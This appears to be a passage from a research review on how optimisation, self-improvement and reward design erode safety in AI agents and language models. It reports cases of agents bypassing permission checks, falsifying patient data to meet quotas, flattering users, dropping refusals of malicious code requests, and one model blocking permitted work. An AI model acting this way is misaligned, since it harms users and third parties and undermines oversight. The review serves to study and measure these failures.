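*Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions* (Shabadi and Alur, 2025) uses VaR and CVaR to choose which agents should work on a task together. It represents the options as a network in which each arrow is an agent that does one part of the task, and each path from start to finish is a chain of agents that can do the whole task. Each agent's run has a loss, such as how close a drone came to an obstacle, and the chain's loss is the largest of its agents' losses. The method looks for the chain whose loss has the lowest VaR or CVaR.

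Shabadi and Alur designed one of their tests to show that two routes with the same success rate can differ in tail risk. A drone can take either route, and both complete the task with probability 1. Maximising the success rate therefore gives no basis for choosing between them, but one route has larger obstacles, so the other has the lower tail risk.

Testing every chain quickly becomes impractical because the number of chains can grow exponentially with the size of the network. The algorithm instead splits the risk budget α among the agents in a chain. Suppose the budget is 10% and there are two agents. If each agent's loss exceeds q in at most 5% of runs, the chain's loss exceeds q in at most 10%, even if the agents tend to fail together. If their losses are independent, the figure is at most 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%, so the 10% bound is only slightly too cautious.

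Giving a larger share of the budget to an agent with a riskier job lowers that agent's VaR estimate, so an equal split is not always best. The algorithm therefore divides the budget into small units and works through the network from the start. At each junction, it records the best partial chain for each amount of budget used so far, then extends these chains.

Shabadi and Alur tested the algorithm on four simulated control tasks: flying the drone, crossing a grid of rooms, moving a robot arm and playing a game about carrying boxes. In all four, it chose the same chain as a search that tested every path. They also checked its loss estimates on 10,000 fresh runs. Estimates meant to hold in 90% of runs held in 89.8% to 91.2% of them. In the grid of rooms, where each chain has eight agents, the algorithm gave one agent 23% of the budget and another none.

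These results may not carry over to language-model agents, which Shabadi and Alur did not test. Their proof that the chosen chain is close to the best one assumes that the agents' losses are independent. In a test with artificial losses, the estimates stayed reasonable up to a correlation of about 0.25 between any two agents, but were poor when the losses were identical. In a chain of language models, an early mistake can easily cause later ones, so losses could be highly correlated. Shabadi and Alur also note that language-model agents may have no well-defined loss function. A model or a person would then have to judge each run, which can be expensive and unreliable.

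The method also minimises only risk. It assumes that every chain in the network can do the task, so it could choose one that seldom finishes unless the loss included failure to finish. In the invoice example, it would choose D.

### Adding tasks that carry no risk

A violation rate also depends on which tasks the developers include. Suppose the company adds 9,000 questions, such as "When did we last pay this supplier?", to its 1,000 payment tasks, and the agent cannot send money while answering these questions. C still has violations in 150 runs, but its violation rate falls from 15% to 1.5%, which is within a 2% budget. In general, if a share s of tasks can lead to a violation and the rate among those tasks is r, the overall rate is s × r.

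If A and C answer the added questions equally well, a weighted sum still ranks them as before, because the differences in completion and in violations both shrink tenfold. But removing checks may also help with harmless tasks if, say, the approval step sometimes holds up a simple question. Suppose C answers 2 percentage points more of the harmless questions than A. Over all 10,000 tasks, C's completion rate is then 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 points higher than A's, and its violation rate is 0.1 × 14 = 1.4 points higher. A now beats C only if w is above 2, compared with 10/14, or about 0.71, on the payment tasks alone. With w = 1, adding the harmless questions changes the winner from A to C.

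Bourigault and colleagues observe that, during a run, a language-model agent seldom reaches the situations that lead to its worst outcomes, such as a step at which a tool has returned a wrong value. Complete test runs therefore mostly test other situations. Where the test environment allows it, their method starts tests directly from chosen situations and uses a model of the whole workflow to estimate the CVaR.

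Developers can avoid the dilution by reporting violations as a share of the tasks in which a violation was possible. They may have trouble identifying those tasks, because an agent can find a way to cause harm in a task that looked harmless.

### What a combined score should disclose

There is still a good case for combining measures. A company that can deploy only one configuration has to rank them somehow, and declining to choose a weight doesn't avoid the trade-off. If a team reads both columns of the invoice table and picks B, its choice makes sense only if a wrong payment is between 1/3 and 1.4 times as bad as an unfinished invoice. If the team writes that range down, the finance director can see it and disagree.

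Rabanser and colleagues combine their reliability measures so that people can compare agents. They use equal weights by default but say other uses may call for different weights. For creative work, for example, they would let developers leave out the measure of whether an agent takes the same steps each time. Ramirez and colleagues accept penalties for soft preferences but object to fixed penalties for requirements that nobody is supposed to trade away.

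Even a strict limit on risk may depend on weights. *Smart Data Portfolios* (Yalta and Yalta, 2026) proposes rules for choosing the data that companies use to train AI. Yalta and Yalta argue that performance and risk should stay separate. Under their rules, a regulator caps the risk, and each company gets the best performance it can below the cap and publishes which kinds of data it used. But their measure of risk covers unfair treatment, poorly documented data and unstable performance, so someone still has to decide how much each counts.

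A combined score is defensible if readers can recalculate the ranking with their own weights. To do this, they need the quality and violation rate of every configuration, the severity scale, the weight used, and the reason for choosing it. Stating the range of weights over which the winner stays the same also helps. B wins at w = 1 and at any other weight from 1/3 to 1.4, so a reader who thinks a wrong payment is twice as bad as an unfinished invoice can see that A is the better choice.

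If losses can be measured by size, the developers should report the mean, the largest single loss, and the conditional value at risk (CVaR), along with the share of worst outcomes that the CVaR averages. They should say how many of the tasks could have led to a violation. They should also list what the score leaves out, or readers may assume that a high "reliability" score means the agent is safe.

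## How automated search settles on unsafe configurations

Automated optimisers usually work in rounds. In each round, a language model edits the prompts, tools or code of the current configuration, and the variant with the highest quality score becomes the starting point for the next round.

Risk can rise in this loop even if nobody lifts a constraint or deletes a safety component. Suppose the invoice agent's optimiser cannot change the approval step but can edit the agent's messages. One variant puts twenty invoices into each approval request. The finance clerk, who used to look at every payment, now approves the whole list at a glance. The approval step catches fewer wrong payments, but the agent settles more invoices by the end of the day, so the optimiser keeps the variant.

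Automated search systematically increases risk when the score ignores risk and riskier variants tend to score higher. If risky and safe variants scored equally well on average, risk would drift up or down only by chance. Riskier variants often score higher because checks take time and a refusal leaves a task unfinished. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that gets around a permission, earns a high score for the task and saves the trick as a reusable skill, which later versions inherit. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) treats this kind of selection as one possible cause of drift, and does not claim that usefulness and safety always conflict.

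### Attributes that the score leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved that, under certain conditions, optimising an incomplete score must end badly. In their model, the state of the world is a list of L numbers, each measuring an attribute that a person cares about. The person's utility U rises continuously with every attribute. Resources are limited, so a state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute. Each attribute k has a minimum value, b_k. A machine receives a proxy score that rises with some attributes and omits the others. It changes the world gradually and eventually raises the proxy as high as possible.

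If this process settles, every attribute the proxy omits is at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy counts. That would increase the proxy, so the process would not have settled yet.

Their example is a system that recommends online content. Its four attributes are advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the proxy counts only advertising revenue and engagement quality, no attribute can fall below zero, and the system starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7.

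| State | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The optimisation helps at first, because the system had neglected revenue and engagement. Past the midpoint it does harm, but the proxy keeps rising, so a developer who watched only the proxy would not notice the change.

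The loss is small here because the floor is zero. The paper's main theorem, which covers larger losses, requires that for every utility level u, the possible states with utility of at least u form a compact set, meaning one that is closed and bounded. If so, fully optimising any incomplete proxy drives utility below any given u, provided the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. If the condition fails, some incomplete proxy can reach its maximum without forcing utility down in this way. Suppose there are two attributes, utility is their sum, and the sum can be at most 100. The machine can then trade one attribute for the other at a constant rate forever, and the person loses nothing. If each extra unit of the first attribute instead requires giving up more and more of the second, without limit, utility eventually collapses.

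For an agent, the proxy is the pass rate and safety is the omitted attribute. The theorem fits this case only loosely. Its proof assumes that reducing safety frees something that raises the score, so it gives no reason to expect a search to drop a check that takes no time and blocks no tasks. The theorem also assumes that the machine optimises the proxy fully, whereas a real search may stop after twenty rounds. Because a violation rate cannot exceed 100%, the losses can grow without limit only if the harm from a single violation can. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that people can do better by updating the proxy as the world changes, which for an agent would mean measuring risk again during the search.

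Including every attribute does not guarantee a good proxy either. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies a proxy that gives a little credit for a stepping stone towards the real goal. In its main example, the goal gives a large reward M, but reaching it commits the agent to a very long stay in an ordinary state. If the proxy gives M/20 for each step at the stepping stone, the agent gets more reward on average by never leaving it.

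### A coding workflow that stopped refusing

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested how self-improvement affects agents' safety. They use "misevolution" for self-improvement that causes unintended harm. One experiment used AFlow, a program that writes an agent's workflow as code and searches for better versions. The underlying model was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model from 2024, and the first workflow had a single step that generated an answer. AFlow revised the workflow for 20 rounds on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and accuracy on the validation problems rose from 81.6% to 93.3%.

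The researchers then tested the first and final workflows on the 160 requests for malicious code in the RedCode-Gen benchmark. Refusals fell from 58 (36.3%) to 9 (5.6%), and harmful completions rose from 87 (54.4%) to 133 (83.1%). AFlow's score could not reflect this change because it was based on HumanEval, which contains ordinary programming problems.

The harmless-looking final workflow generates three solutions independently, and a voting step, which the paper calls an ensemble node, picks one. Shao and colleagues trace the harm to this step, because it tended to pick more detailed answers. In their example, the request was for a program that sends spam on orders from a remote server. Two of the programs only printed a message saying that they had contacted the server. The third connected and read the server's orders, and the voting step chose that one. On an ordinary programming problem,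 picking the more detailed solution probably helps.

A rough calculation supports this account. Suppose each of the three attempts independently refuses 36.3% of the time, and the voting step picks any answer over a refusal. The workflow then refuses only when all three attempts do, which happens 0.363³, or about 4.8%, of the time, close to the observed 5.6%. But the attempts were probably not independent, since the model ran with little randomness and some requests are more obviously malicious than others. If attempts tend to refuse together, the workflow would refuse more than 4.8% of the time, so something else in it may also have reduced refusals. The researchers support their explanation with an example rather than an ablation of the voting step, so it is uncertain how much of the reduction came from voting.

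The result also comes from one optimised workflow, built on a model that already complied with most malicious requests. It still shows that a search can greatly reduce refusals without removing anything. The refusals came from the model itself, so a list of protected files like the one Ursekar and colleagues use would not have preserved them.

### Self-training, memory and partial repairs

Shao and colleagues found similar losses when agents changed their own model or memory. The table shows one result for each type of change and the effect of a simple repair, all in percentages.

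| What changed | Quality, before and after | Safety measure | Before | After | After repair |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Workflow (AFlow) | 81.6 to 93.3, HumanEval | Refusals, RedCode-Gen | 36.3 | 5.6 | 13.1 |
| Memory (SE-Agent) | 46.0 to 60.0, SWE-bench subset | Refusals, RedCode-Gen | 99.4 | 54.4 | 66.9 |
| Model (Absolute Zero, 7B base) | 17.5 to 25.3, LiveCodeBench | Safe responses, HarmBench | 64.0 | 59.5 | 62.75 |

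In Absolute Zero, a model invents coding problems, tries to solve them and trains on the results. The researchers tested four models trained this way, and all four scored worse after training on every safety benchmark they were given. The worst case was a 7-billion-parameter coding model, whose refusal rate on RedCode-Gen fell from 31.3% to 0.6% while its LiveCodeBench score rose from 19.9% to 31.7%. When the researchers repeated the training and tested two models every ten steps, safety declined gradually.

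The invented problems contained nothing harmful. As a check, the researchers also trained the 7-billion-parameter coding model to copy the correct solutions instead of learning by trial and error. It then responded safely to 52.25% of HarmBench requests, compared with 63.5% after the usual self-training and 70.5% before either kind of training. The researchers suspect that pressure to improve at the task is the main cause of the decline. But copying reduced safety more than trial and error did, so much of the decline may come from narrow training in general, whether or not a search selects for high scores.

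SEAgent operates a computer and trains on increasingly difficult tasks that it sets itself. After training, its success rate in the code editor VS Code rose from 13.0% to 40.5%, but its rate of unsafe completions on a separate safety test also rose, from 39.5% to 55.3%. Before training, it refused to insert a horrific picture into an ordinary video to frighten viewers, and afterwards it did so. However, unsafe completions in tasks with CAPTCHAs fell from 44.4% to 12.5%.

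Another system, SE-Agent, keeps its model unchanged but summarises its past attempts at coding tasks and reads the summaries before starting new ones. After three rounds, it solved 30 of 50 software problems, up from 23, but its rate of harmful completions on RedCode-Gen rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

An agent can also learn to pursue the wrong goal from its memory. In another test, the researchers wrote records of past interactions in which users rated bad decisions highly. The records for a medical adviser showed that reassurance satisfied users 99% of the time and advice to go to an emergency room 1% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro then told a user who had been shot in the chest to rest and breathe deeply. It acted unsafely in 39 of 40 such cases in one run, and GPT-5 did so in 14. Without the records, none of the seven models acted unsafely. These rates don't indicate how often an agent would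 build up such a history by itself. In a simulation, a customer-service agent that did build its own history behaved stably for about 50 rounds. It then granted one unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to treat refunds as the way to earn good ratings.

The researchers also found many security flaws in tools that agents wrote for themselves. When an agent had to reuse such a tool in a more sensitive task, 65.5% of test cases ended unsafely, on average across eight models. This experiment has no "before" condition, so it is more about careless programming than about a loss of safety over time.

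The repairs took little effort and were only partly effective. Telling the voting step to avoid unsafe solutions recovered about a quarter of AFlow's lost refusals. Telling SE-Agent to treat memories as references rather than rules recovered a little more than a quarter. Extra training on 1,000 pairs of responses chosen for safety recovered nearly three-quarters of the Absolute Zero model's loss, which was much smaller.

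The SE-Agent repair is the most informative because the agent still solved 60% of its software problems. At least part of the lost safety was therefore unnecessary for that level of performance. The search had stopped at the less safe configuration, and a safer one would not have raised the pass rate. A developer still has to know where to put such an instruction. Shao and colleagues point out that they could fix the voting step only after the search had created it and they had found the problem.

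### How much risk selection adds

A comparison of the first and last configurations leaves open how the risk got in. The optimiser may have proposed mostly risky variants, or it may have proposed a mixture and kept the risky ones. Gong and colleagues separate the two with the *selection-induced risk shift*:

Δ = Σ pₖrₖ − Σ qₖrₖ

Here rₖ is the risk of candidate k, qₖ is its share of the proposals, and pₖ is its share after selection. The first sum is the average risk of the candidates the optimiser keeps, and the second is the average risk of the proposals. A positive Δ means selection favours riskier candidates.

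Suppose the invoice company uses A and the optimiser's next five candidates are A to E, in equal shares. Their violation rates are 1%, 6%, 15%, 0.4% and 3%, averaging 5.08%. An optimiser that ranks them only by completed tasks picks C, and the shift is 15 − 5.08 = 9.92 percentage points. The company's violation rate rises by 14 points, from 1% to 15%, and the other 4.08 points arise because the proposals were riskier than A on average. If the optimiser keeps B and C with equal weight, the shift is 5.42 points. With a risk budget of 2%, it picks A, and the shift is −4.08 points.

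The formula also makes precise the earlier point about scores that ignore risk. Let wₖ = pₖ/qₖ, which is above 1 for candidates that selection favours. Since the average of wₖ over the proposals is 1,

Δ = Σ qₖ(wₖ − 1)rₖ

This is the covariance between wₖ and risk. It is zero if all the proposals are equally risky, or if the candidates that selection favours are as risky on average as the rest. Searches that score safety as well as quality, such as AgentBreeder and Harmony Harness, are designed to make it negative.

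To measure the shift, developers have to keep the rejected candidates and test them for risk under the same conditions as the winner. They also need to use fresh runs, because a winner's risk can look too low on the data used to select it. Gong and colleagues illustrate the formula with two imaginary candidates but do not apply it to a real search. An experiment like the one with AFlow could supply the data if the researchers ran RedCode-Gen on every workflow the search proposed, not just the first and last.

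### Does selection remove safety components?

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) go further in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, arguing that selection tends to eliminate safeguards. Once an agent can rewrite its own structure, they reason, its guardrails and permission checks become things to optimise like any others, while a dangerous tool stays in its library because it is useful. Their case studies tested whether planted attacks survive in two open-source agent frameworks. In one framework, all 40 attacks survived, which is a serious weakness, but the studies did not measure how often a search discards a working safeguard.

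The AFlow experiment doesn't measure whether search discards safety components, because its first workflow had none. The closest measurement is in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Language models repeatedly edited small programs that had to check a user's permission before acting. Some were instructed to reduce running costs and others to make the code clearer. The original program checked permission on every request. A typical cost-saving edit stored the result and checked again only when the user's access token had a new version number. Programs with this edit cost less to run and passed every test.

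After four rounds, the researchers changed the rules so that someone further up the chain could revoke a permission without changing the token. After this change, 22 of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had edited acted without permission. The original programs and those edited by Qwen3 Coder all still worked. Programs edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to block permitted work instead.

In this experiment, optimisation weakened a safety check, but the weakness only mattered once the rules changed, and it depended heavily on which model did the editing. Because the editing model proposed the weaker check, the result is more about what optimisers propose than what selection keeps. The claim that selection itself removes working safeguards is plausible wherever a safeguard lowers the score, but it is still an argument, and nobody in this literature has yet counted how often this happens.

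### Why known failures stay in use

An unsafe configuration can remain in use even after tests have exposed it. Zhang and colleagues ran 48 searches with components from two systems that evolve programs, OpenEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine. In 22 of them, the search kept choosing the same unsafe program through 100 rounds of editing, although its archive held a correct alternative every time. The archive ranked programs by scores from before the rules changed, so the old winner still ranked first. The same thing happened in 12 of 24 searches that used Casbin, an open-source tool for managing permissions.

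When the researchers rescored the archived programs under the new rules, all 48 searches chose a program that was correct on the original tests. On independently written tests, 3 of those 48 programs were still unsafe after 60 rounds.

Applying the new tests only to the program that the editor would revise next left unsafe programs in use in 132 of 432 cases. Applying them only to the program in use reduced this number to zero on the original tests, even when the editor was working from an unsafe program.

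Failures also persist because, under a common rule, the current program keeps running if it and all proposed replacements fail the tests. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each had two attempts to repair each of the same 42 failed programs. Every proposed replacement failed in 6 cases for GPT and 8 for Sonnet. In all 14 cases, going back to the original program restored safety, while keeping the current one did not. Going back works only if the older program passes the current tests. If no program passes, the system has to pause.

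Recovery also went better when the editor restarted from the original program than when it tried to repair the failed one, though the advantage varied between models. Searches that ran the full tests in every round, or returned to an earlier program that passed the current tests, kept much of the benefit. Their final programs in the main experiment were all correct and cut running costs by more than 43% on average, excluding the cost of the tests. These tasks were small and had clear rules about who may do what. A team that evolves a coding workflow can't write such a complete test for every harmful request.

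### The same pressure within one run

An agent can also search during a single task, by trying something, seeing that it has missed a target and trying something else. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents break rules to reach a performance target. Each of its 40 scenarios gives the agent a role, rules, a multi-step task and a target in a simulated workplace where it can run commands and edit files.

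In one scenario, the agent recruits patients for a clinical trial and has to invite at least 50 a day. The database holds 55 patients, but only 30 have a laboratory value at or below the limit of 10.0, and the other 25 have 10.5. The model MiniMax M2.7 treated the 10.5 values as probable typing errors, replaced them with invented ones and met the quota. An honest agent would have invited 30 people and missed the quota, so a score that counted invitations would rank the falsified run higher.

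Every scenario has two versions, one in which the model is told to achieve the outcome ("we must ensure...") and one in which it is told only that a lot depends on it. Four language models rated the severity of each run from 0 to 5, with no model rating its own runs, and a median of 3 or more counted as a violation. The current version of the paper covers twelve models, most of them released in 2026. Nine had violations in at least 25% of runs. The table shows five of the twelve.

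| Model | All runs | Target stated | Outcome demanded |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.2% | 25.0% | 17.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 36.2% | 27.5% | 45.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 43.8% | 45.0% | 42.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.8% | 56.4% | 69.2% |

Models broke the rules more often when the prompt demanded the outcome. In 50 pairs of runs, a model broke them only when the prompt made this demand, and in 30 pairs only when it did not. Both versions of the prompt include a target, so the benchmark can't show how many of the violations the target caused. Measuring that would require a third version without a target.

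Few of the violations happened because a model didn't know the rules. When Li and colleagues later asked each model to judge its own runs, Grok 4.20 rated 46 of its 49 violations as unethical, and GPT-5.5 rated 14 of its 17 as unethical. Having the same model review its runs might therefore catch many violations before they do harm, but it could also block honest runs.

Newer models were not reliably safer. The violation rate rose from 6.3% for GPT-5.1 to 21.2% for GPT-5.5, and from 40.0% for Grok 4.1 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. It fell in five of the nine model families compared, but none of those drops was clearly larger than chance. Claude Opus 4.7 had no violations, but with only 40 scenarios tested, its true violation rate in scenarios like these could still be as high as about 9%.

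The scenarios are invented, no human checked the ratings, and the test leaves out long-term memory and lasting relationships with users. Li and colleagues also ran every model in the same harness, so their results compare models rather than whole configurations. A later benchmark, *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), tests persistent agents for rule violations in realistic work environments.

One finding nevertheless suggests that the rest of the configuration matters a great deal. In two scenarios, the agent analyses experimental data, checks whether the results pass a statistical threshold and writes a report. Violations occurred in 66.7% of runs when the report was for a journal submission, but in only 4.5% when it was for a grant renewal. The two scenarios may differ in other ways, but if the job description accounts for even part of that gap, an optimiser that rewrites prompts could raise the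 violation rate sharply without changing any safety components.

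## Safety training and benchmark scores in language models

AFlow's search weakened refusals that the language model had learned in training. Developers teach a model to refuse dangerous requests by rewarding some answers more than others. The safeguard is then one term in a reward, so developers can weaken it without deleting anything.

### How a reward combines helpfulness and safety

Once a model has learned from a huge amount of text, developers usually train it to imitate examples of good answers, a step known as *supervised fine-tuning*. Reinforcement learning often follows, with a grader's score for each answer as the reward. A simple mixed reward is

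reward = w₁ × helpfulness + w₂ × safety

Lowering w₂ works like lowering the penalty for violations in the invoice agent's score, so an unsafe answer can outscore a safe one with a smaller advantage in helpfulness.

Changing other terms can have the same effect. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describes a training method that compares each answer with the model's other answers to the same prompt:

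advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. Doubling every weight doubles both the numerator and the denominator of the advantage, so its value stays the same. Only the ratios between the weights matter, so adding a new term can dilute the safety term even if the safety weight w₂ doesn't change.

Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a business plan with a serious flaw. The existing reward gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5. The developers add a signal that favours answers users like, which gives the frank answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9. If the new signal has weight v, the totals are 0.8 + 0.4v and 0.5 + 0.9v, so the flattering answer scores higher when v is above 0.6. Suppose two changes each add such a signal with a weight of 0.4. With either change alone, the frank answer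 still scores higher, by 0.96 to 0.86. With both, the flattering answer scores higher, by 1.22 to 1.12, but a team that tests each change separately would approve them both.

The mix of prompts can also act as a weight. For general requests, DeepSeek-AI assigns each prompt to either a helpfulness set or a safety set and scores the answer only for that quality. The balance between helpfulness and safety then depends partly on how many prompts each set contains.

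Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers, with and without a safety term in its reward. The term, one of four, penalised harmful content in the thinking or the answer. Without it, the share of safe responses to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) fell from 98.4% to 66.4%. The model's maths score fell from 93.1% to 90.6%, and its score on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench rose from 33.7% to 34.3%, probably a difference of one problem. A developer who looked only at the programming score would have had no reason to restore the term.

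### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, and the update made the model overly flattering. The case shows how a change in the balance of rewards can get through a release process. OpenAI published two accounts of the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April 2025 and a longer one on 2 May. The update combined several changes, intended among other things to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One of them added a reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

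OpenAI tests many small training changes independently and then combines them in one model. In its early assessment, these changes each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the influence of its "primary reward signal", which had been holding sycophancy in check. The signal was still part of the reward, and OpenAI does not say what it measured.

The update then did well in two kinds of test. Offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, covered maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. In A/B tests, which give a new version to a small number of users, people seemed to like it. OpenAI judges A/B tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The thumbs ratings had also become part of the reward, so the A/B tests partly measured what the training had just optimised. Flattery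 that raised the reward would probably have improved the A/B results too.

Some testers felt that something was off, and others worried about the model's tone and style. None of them explicitly reported sycophancy, although OpenAI had been discussing that risk for some time. The release process had no test for sycophancy, and it did not yet include the company's research on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI relied on good numbers rather than a few people's impressions.

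The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse, as well as flattering them. Late that night, the company changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In its first account, OpenAI promised to give users' long-term satisfaction more weight, revise the training and let more users test models before release. In the second, it said it would change how it decides on releases by adding sycophancy tests and treating problems such as deception, unreliability and personality issues as reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches on the basis of indirect measurements or testers' judgement, even when A/B tests look good. This rule works like a risk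 constraint, because popularity with users can't make up for a failure. But OpenAI gave no numerical limit, so the rule depends on whether the people in charge are willing to use it.

In these accounts, OpenAI is candid about the decision but gives little evidence about the cause. It reports no measurements of sycophancy before and after the update, and no ablation in which it retrained the model without the thumbs signal. It says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift and that memory sometimes made the effects worse, so how much each change contributed is uncertain.

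### Early measurements of the alignment tax

In the GPT-4o case, a model became more popular as one of its safeguards weakened. Many researchers have asked, conversely, whether safety training makes a model less capable. They call such a loss of capability an *alignment tax* or *safety tax*.

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) measured the effect of a prompt that described a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Small models did significantly worse with the prompt, while models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better. On a separate language test, the prompt slightly lowered performance at every size.

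Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used reinforcement learning to train GPT-3 on people's preferences, producing InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. This training lowered its scores on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and translation from French to English. Mixing some of the original text-prediction training into the reinforcement learning greatly reduced these losses, and people liked the answers just as much. Most of the training taught the model to follow instructions, so the losses did not come mainly from making it safer. People preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the same-sized GPT-3 about 85% of the time, a sharp rise in quality by the measure OpenAI cared about most.

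### "Safety Tax" in reasoning models

The best-known evidence that safety training can greatly lower benchmark scores comes from *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a reasoning model made by further training of Qwen-32B, on 1,000 harmful requests paired with suitable responses. They tried two datasets. SafeChain's responses contain long reasoning about the request, while every DirectRefusal response has the same one-line thought, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. They then measured the model's accuracy on three maths and science benchmarks and how often it gave harmful answers to 1,000 new harmful requests.

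| Model | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen-32B, before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B, after reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Reasoning training had made the model much more capable and much less safe, as self-training did in the experiments by Shao and colleagues. DirectRefusal then removed nearly all the harmful answers but left the model less accurate than before it learned to reason. The model's score on AIME, a competition with 30 hard maths problems, fell from 12 correct answers to 4. DirectRefusal reduced accuracy by about 0.52 points for each point of harm it removed, and SafeChain reduced it by about 0.24.

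These losses may be due more to the training data than to safety itself. A model trained on 1,000 examples of one-line reasoning, and no harmless problems that need long reasoning, could easily learn to reason less about everything. SafeChain, which has longer reasoning, did less damage. It lowered another reasoning model's accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, by only 1 point, while reducing harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the loss was small because SafeChain's responses came from a model similar to the one tested, DeepSeek32B.

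In another model, LIMO32B, SafeChain reduced GPQA accuracy from 49.5% to 41.4%, while harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. Accuracy fell without any gain in safety, so this result is a failure of training, not a trade-off. The measure of harm is also crude because it counts every harmful answer equally, even though one of the paper's examples of a "harmful" request is for a Spanish swear word.

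Huang and colleagues say the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. However, they used only supervised fine-tuning, and all three of their reasoning models came from Qwen-32B. They note that reinforcement learning might give different results.

A benchmark score can also fall because a model refuses to answer, even if it has lost no ability. DeepSeek-R1 scored 63.7% on a Chinese test of factual knowledge, while the company's earlier model scored 68.0%. DeepSeek-AI reports that safety training led R1 to refuse "certain queries", and that it would have scored over 70% without that training. A refusal counts as a failure on the test whether or not an answer would have done harm, so the lower score doesn't show whether the refusals were worthwhile.

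### Safety training at little cost

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, used the same DirectRefusal data and avoided most of the loss. They compared ordinary fine-tuning, which can change all of a model's parameters, with *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA). LoRA leaves each original matrix of parameters W unchanged and adds a restricted correction:

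W′ = W + (α/r)BA

The matrix B has r columns, A has r rows, and α sets the size of the correction. With r = 1, a correction to a 5,000-by-5,000 matrix needs 10,000 new numbers, compared with 25 million for a full update.

In tests on three reasoning models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, full fine-tuning made the models safer but less accurate, as in *Safety Tax*. LoRA with r = 1 made them about as safe while keeping accuracy close to the original in maths, science and programming. The 14-billion-parameter model lost a little accuracy in programming, and the smallest model sometimes improved. The models could therefore be made about as safe without most of the accuracy loss caused by full fine-tuning.

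Xue and Mirzasoleiman's explanation is that refusing harmful requests requires a change in only a few directions, whereas full fine-tuning also changes many others on which reasoning depends. In a simplified linear model, they proved that the loss on the old skill is at most about

C × Δ / D

Here C is the loss of a model that has learned nothing, Δ is how far r exceeds what the new skill needs, and D measures how many directions the old skill is spread over. If Δ is 4 and D is 100, the loss is at most about 4% of C. If D is 5, it could reach 80%. LoRA should therefore protect complex skills better than simple ones. It failed to give a good trade-off on a small model without reasoning training. This fits the theory, but the model's size could also be the reason. The safety results cover plain harmful requests, not jailbreaks, which were not tested.

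Sun and colleagues also report little loss, in this case using reinforcement learning on safety and reasoning problems together. At each step, they calculate one change to the parameters that would improve safety and another that would improve reasoning. If the two conflict, they remove the part of the safety change that directly opposes the reasoning change. For example, if reasoning improves in the direction (1, 0) and safety in the direction (−1, 2), the safety change becomes (0, 2). This prevents a loss of reasoning only if the steps are very small, but developers can keep them small during training.

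| Model size (parameters) | Average capability, before and after | Safe responses to jailbreaks, before and after |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1.5 billion | 45.9% to 47.4% | 56.0% to 98.0% |
| 7 billion | 65.5% to 64.8% | 53.2% to 98.4% |
| 14 billion | 73.4% to 73.8% | 56.0% to 100.0% |

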